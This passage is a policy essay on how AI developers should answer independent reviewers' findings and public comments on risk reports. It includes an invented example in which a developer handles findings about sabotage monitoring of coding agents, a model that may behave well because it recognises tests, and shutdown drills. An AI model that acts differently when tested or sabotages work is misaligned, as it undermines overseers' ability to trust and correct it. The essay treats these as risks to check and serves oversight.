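Some answers will contain trade secrets or details that could help an attacker. The public log should still show whether the developer accepts the finding, because that decision is almost never secret in itself. It should also include the ground for withholding the reasons. Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting its risk reports (legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) but says its reasons are "not limited to" them. A rule should instead list every permitted ground. The reviewer should receive the full answer, and disputes over redactions should follow the same procedure as disputes over the review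 itself.

### Who judges an answer, and what if it is empty?

Letting readers judge a developer's response requires no extra resources and works well when the subject attracts experts with time to spare, though most findings won't attract them. The reviewer could judge the response instead, but she may be reluctant to admit that a rebuttal of her own work is good.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses review editors to ensure that all substantive comments on a draft receive consideration (IPCC, 2024). A review editor for AI risk reports could be a retired researcher or an academic with no stake in a developer, and a regulator or an independent board should appoint her. She would decide only whether the developer's answer addresses the reviewer's finding. If she also decided who was right, she would become a second reviewer, and the developer might face the veto it feared.

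The most serious objection to a duty to respond is that companies will comply without thinking. AI makes this much easier, and AI developers have better access to it than anyone. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines a US agency instructing a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given that order might start to doubt the policy while writing its defence, whereas a model would probably just produce the rebuttals.

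A rule can't force a company to keep an open mind, but it can make empty answers easier to spot by requiring details that outsiders can check, such as a changed paragraph or a test result. Aida also suggests that agencies disclose when they use AI for this work, and perhaps which models and prompts. For material findings, the person who signs could meet the reviewer for an hour, which would quickly show whether he understood the criticism.

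An answer can be substantive even if it changes nothing. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) refers to a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no responsive change in the text. Some of those comments were presumably wrong. A review editor who counted only changes would push developers towards cosmetic edits.

### Silence and false statements

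A public list of unanswered findings costs little to run, and a company could accept one voluntarily. It works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety. For other companies, the strict version of the duty removes the benefit of silence by barring the developer from relying on the disputed claim until it answers. If it ignores a finding about its refusal tests, for example, it can't cite those tests as evidence in its next system card. A regulator could also presume that the finding is correct and fine the developer for each day it doesn't answer.

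If an answer contains a false statement, the developer should correct it within ten days in every document that repeats it. Fines should apply only to people who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Punishing honest errors would lead developers to write guarded answers again.

A first version of the rule could read:

> The developer will answer each material finding within 30 days of receiving the final review, and before release if it receives the review at least 30 days before the planned release date. It will accept the finding, accept it in part, reject it with reasons, or defer once to a stated date. The executive responsible for the decision will sign each answer. The developer will publish every finding in the reviewer's words beside its answer, and will give the reviewer any part it withholds from the public. Within 10 days, an independent review editor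 will state whether each answer addresses the finding. The editor may not order a change or delay a release. The developer may not rely on a disputed claim until it has adequately answered the finding.

This wording leaves one gap on purpose. A developer could send a useless answer and still release its model on time. It could no longer use the claim and would have a bad mark on its record, but only a regulator or the company's own board could stop the release.

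### A worked example

This example is invented. A developer called Tarn plans to release its model Tarn 5 on 1 June. It receives the final review on 20 April, so its answers are due on 20 May. The review has 20 findings, six of them material. Tarn accepts two of the six, accepts two in part, rejects one and defers one. Most of the other 14 are small corrections, which it answers in a line each. Part of the log looks like this:

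| No. | Finding | Answer | Reason | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** (material) | Tests of whether the model refuses to help with weapons used only English | Accept | In six other languages, refusals fell from 97% to 88% | New filter by 25 May; Tarn will publish a retest before release |
| **2** (material) | Staff check 1% of coding agents' sessions, too few to support "we would notice sabotage" | Accept in part | Agents that can alter live systems need closer checks; the others work only on copies | Staff check 20% of the first group from 10 May; the claim now covers only that group |
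| **3** (material) | A single engineer could copy the model | Reject | Since March, two people have had to approve every copy; the reviewer saw the approval log on 6 May | Nothing |
| **4** (material) | The model may behave well because it recognises tests | Defer to 30 September | Tarn can't yet measure this reliably | Tarn rates the risk "low" instead of "very low" until then |
| **12** (minor) | A chart gives the wrong number of test runs | Accept | The number is 50, not 500 | Tarn corrected the chart on 2 May |

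Finding 5 says that Tarn has practised shutting the model down only once, at one data centre, with staff who knew the drill was coming. In the reviewer's view, this doesn't support the claim that Tarn can stop the model anywhere within ten minutes. On 20 May Tarn replies:

> We thank the reviewer for this valuable finding. Safety is central to our work, and we have robust shutdown procedures that we continually improve. We will take this feedback into account.

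The review editor fails this answer four days later. Tarn hasn't said whether it accepts the finding, and "robust shutdown procedures" only repeats the claim in dispute. There is also nothing that anyone could check in September. Tarn sends a corrected answer on 29 May:

> We accept this in part. One announced drill does not support the claim for every site. We have changed it to "within ten minutes at our main site; untested elsewhere". We will hold unannounced drills at the other two sites by 30 June and publish the times. We do not agree that the release should wait, because the model will run only at the main site until we have done so.

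The reviewer may still think that Tarn should wait, but she now has a specific argument to dispute. If the model appears at a second site on 15 June, anyone can see that Tarn has broken its commitment.

### Public comments

Public comments should go in a separate log from reviewers' comments. Reviewers have seen the evidence and signed their names, while public commenters may include a leading virologist, people on a lobbyist's mailing list and someone using another person's name. The developer should answer each issue once, however many people raise it. A light rule would require answers only to the most common issues, while a strict rule would cover every material issue, even if only one person raised it.

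Public comments are easy to fake in large numbers, even without a modern chatbot. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments about repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021) reported that New York's attorney general found nearly 18 million of them were fake. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 8.5 million to a secret campaign by broadband companies and about 7.7 million to one college student.

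In newer cases, it is harder to tell whether the named senders wrote the comments. In June 2025 the air-quality authority for the Los Angeles area rejected fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 emails against the plan came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software. The authority asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written the emails. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive suggested they might have forgotten and said AI had not written the emails.

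Five replies can't show how many of 20,000 emails were false, and the authority drew no firm conclusion. About 100 replies would have been enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points either way, if the people who replied resembled those who didn't. Asking within days is best, while people still remember. There have been similar complaints elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes ten Bay Area residents who disowned emails sent in their names. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal after reports of fraudulent support for a data centre's air permits (KSFR, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*, 2026).

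However, not every consultation attracts fake comments. For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran 144 comments from two specialist FCC proceedings through an AI detector, which classed 91% as fully human and only two comments as fully AI-generated. A risk report with a technical readership might attract a similar mix of comments until a release becomes politically controversial.

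A draft recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2021), separates problems that people often lump together. Each needs its own treatment:

- *Mass comments* arrive in large numbers, often as copies of one letter. The developer should group the copies, record how many there were and answer the letter once. The final version, ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), also encourages campaigns to send one comment with many signatures.
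- *Computer-generated comments* deserve the same reading as any others. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, suggest that AI may help people without specialist knowledge to take part, though well-resourced groups may gain more from it. The Technology Policy Institute's post is itself a good argument against a ban, since Claude wrote it.
- *Falsely attributed comments* carry the name of someone who didn't send them. The developer should remove the name, tell that person if it can, and disregard any personal experience described. It should still answer a sound technical argument, which doesn't depend on who made it.

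This approach works because the developer answers arguments instead of counting votes. Fan and Yao found something similar in 36 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of comments may matter more to politicians. Insiders in Los Angeles thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, whose members include elected officials.

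Filters can also shut out real people. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email after receiving long, error-filled submissions written with AI. Staff liked the word limit on the office's web form but worried about people who find such forms difficult, so the office still takes appeals by post, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). A developer could ask commenters to name the claim they dispute and keep their main text to 500 words, while accepting evidence as attachments and offering another way to comment for anyone who needs it.

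### What AI can sort and what people must decide

Software is good at finding duplicate comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) grouped 42.3 million comments on US rules using MinHash, which detects near-identical texts without comparing every pair in full, and then matched agencies' replies to the comments. Depending on the agency, about 27% to 87% of the groups got a response. The FCC had made some of these matches easy to check in 2017 by citing individual comment numbers in its replies, and developers should do the same.

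AI is also fairly good at telling support from opposition, but much less reliable at identifying what a comment is about. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about a US food-benefits rule. The models judged support or opposition correctly 91–96% of the time. When they chose their own themes, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments. When they used a list of 17 categories written by experts, agreement rose to 29.9%, but their accuracy on themes was still only 41–70%. A developer that used a single model would not find out that another model would have produced a different list of issues.

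*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions and found that the order of the opinions biased the models' summaries and that minority views got too little coverage. Neglecting minority views could be serious in a safety review, where only one person may have spotted a dangerous flaw.

A developer also should not ask a model what the public would say. Spangher and colleagues found that only 18–30% of AI-written feedback on proposed rules matched points that people had made. Most of the models agreed most with the government and least with labour unions.

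Tarn receives 3,000 comments. Software finds that 2,340 are copies of four form letters, which leaves 664 different texts (660 individual comments and the four letters). At five minutes each, two people can read everything in about four working days. They use two models from different companies to propose issues, because Tarn's own model shouldn't be the only one sorting complaints about itself. Then they settle on 15 issues. Five repeat the reviewer's findings, seven are new, and three, including one about electricity bills, have nothing to do with the risk report. Two lines from the public log show how little the numbers matter:

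| Issue | Raised by | Answer | Reason | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait for a law on independent testing** | 1,512 comments, including 1,498 copies of one letter | Reject | Nobody knows when such a law will pass, and an independent reviewer has already examined the evidence | Nothing |
| **Hacking tests omit software that small water utilities use** | Comment 2,117, from a water engineer | Accept | Tarn had tested only systems common in large cities | New test before release |

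If Tarn received a million comments, its staff couldn't read them all. It could use models to group the comments, then have people read a random sample from each group and every comment the models grouped differently. People must still decide which issues are material, whether an unusual comment is nonsense or a warning, and what the company will do about it.

### A checklist for judging an answer

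An answer fails if the reply to any of the first four questions is no. The rest apply where relevant.

1. Does the log print the finding in the reviewer's words, or describe the public issue fairly?
2. Does the answer plainly accept, accept in part, reject or defer?
3. Does it deal with the reason the finding matters, and not an easier point nearby?
4. Could the reviewer argue with it, or check it, using what the developer has given her?
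5. If the developer accepted the finding, can you find the changed text or safeguard, or a date for it?
6. If it rejected the finding, does the reason go beyond repeating the original claim?
7. If it deferred, what reduces the risk until the new date, and is this the first deferral?
8. If part of the answer is confidential, can you still see the decision and the ground for secrecy, and has the reviewer read the rest?
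9. Did someone who could have changed the decision sign it?
10. When the promised date passed, had the developer done what it said?
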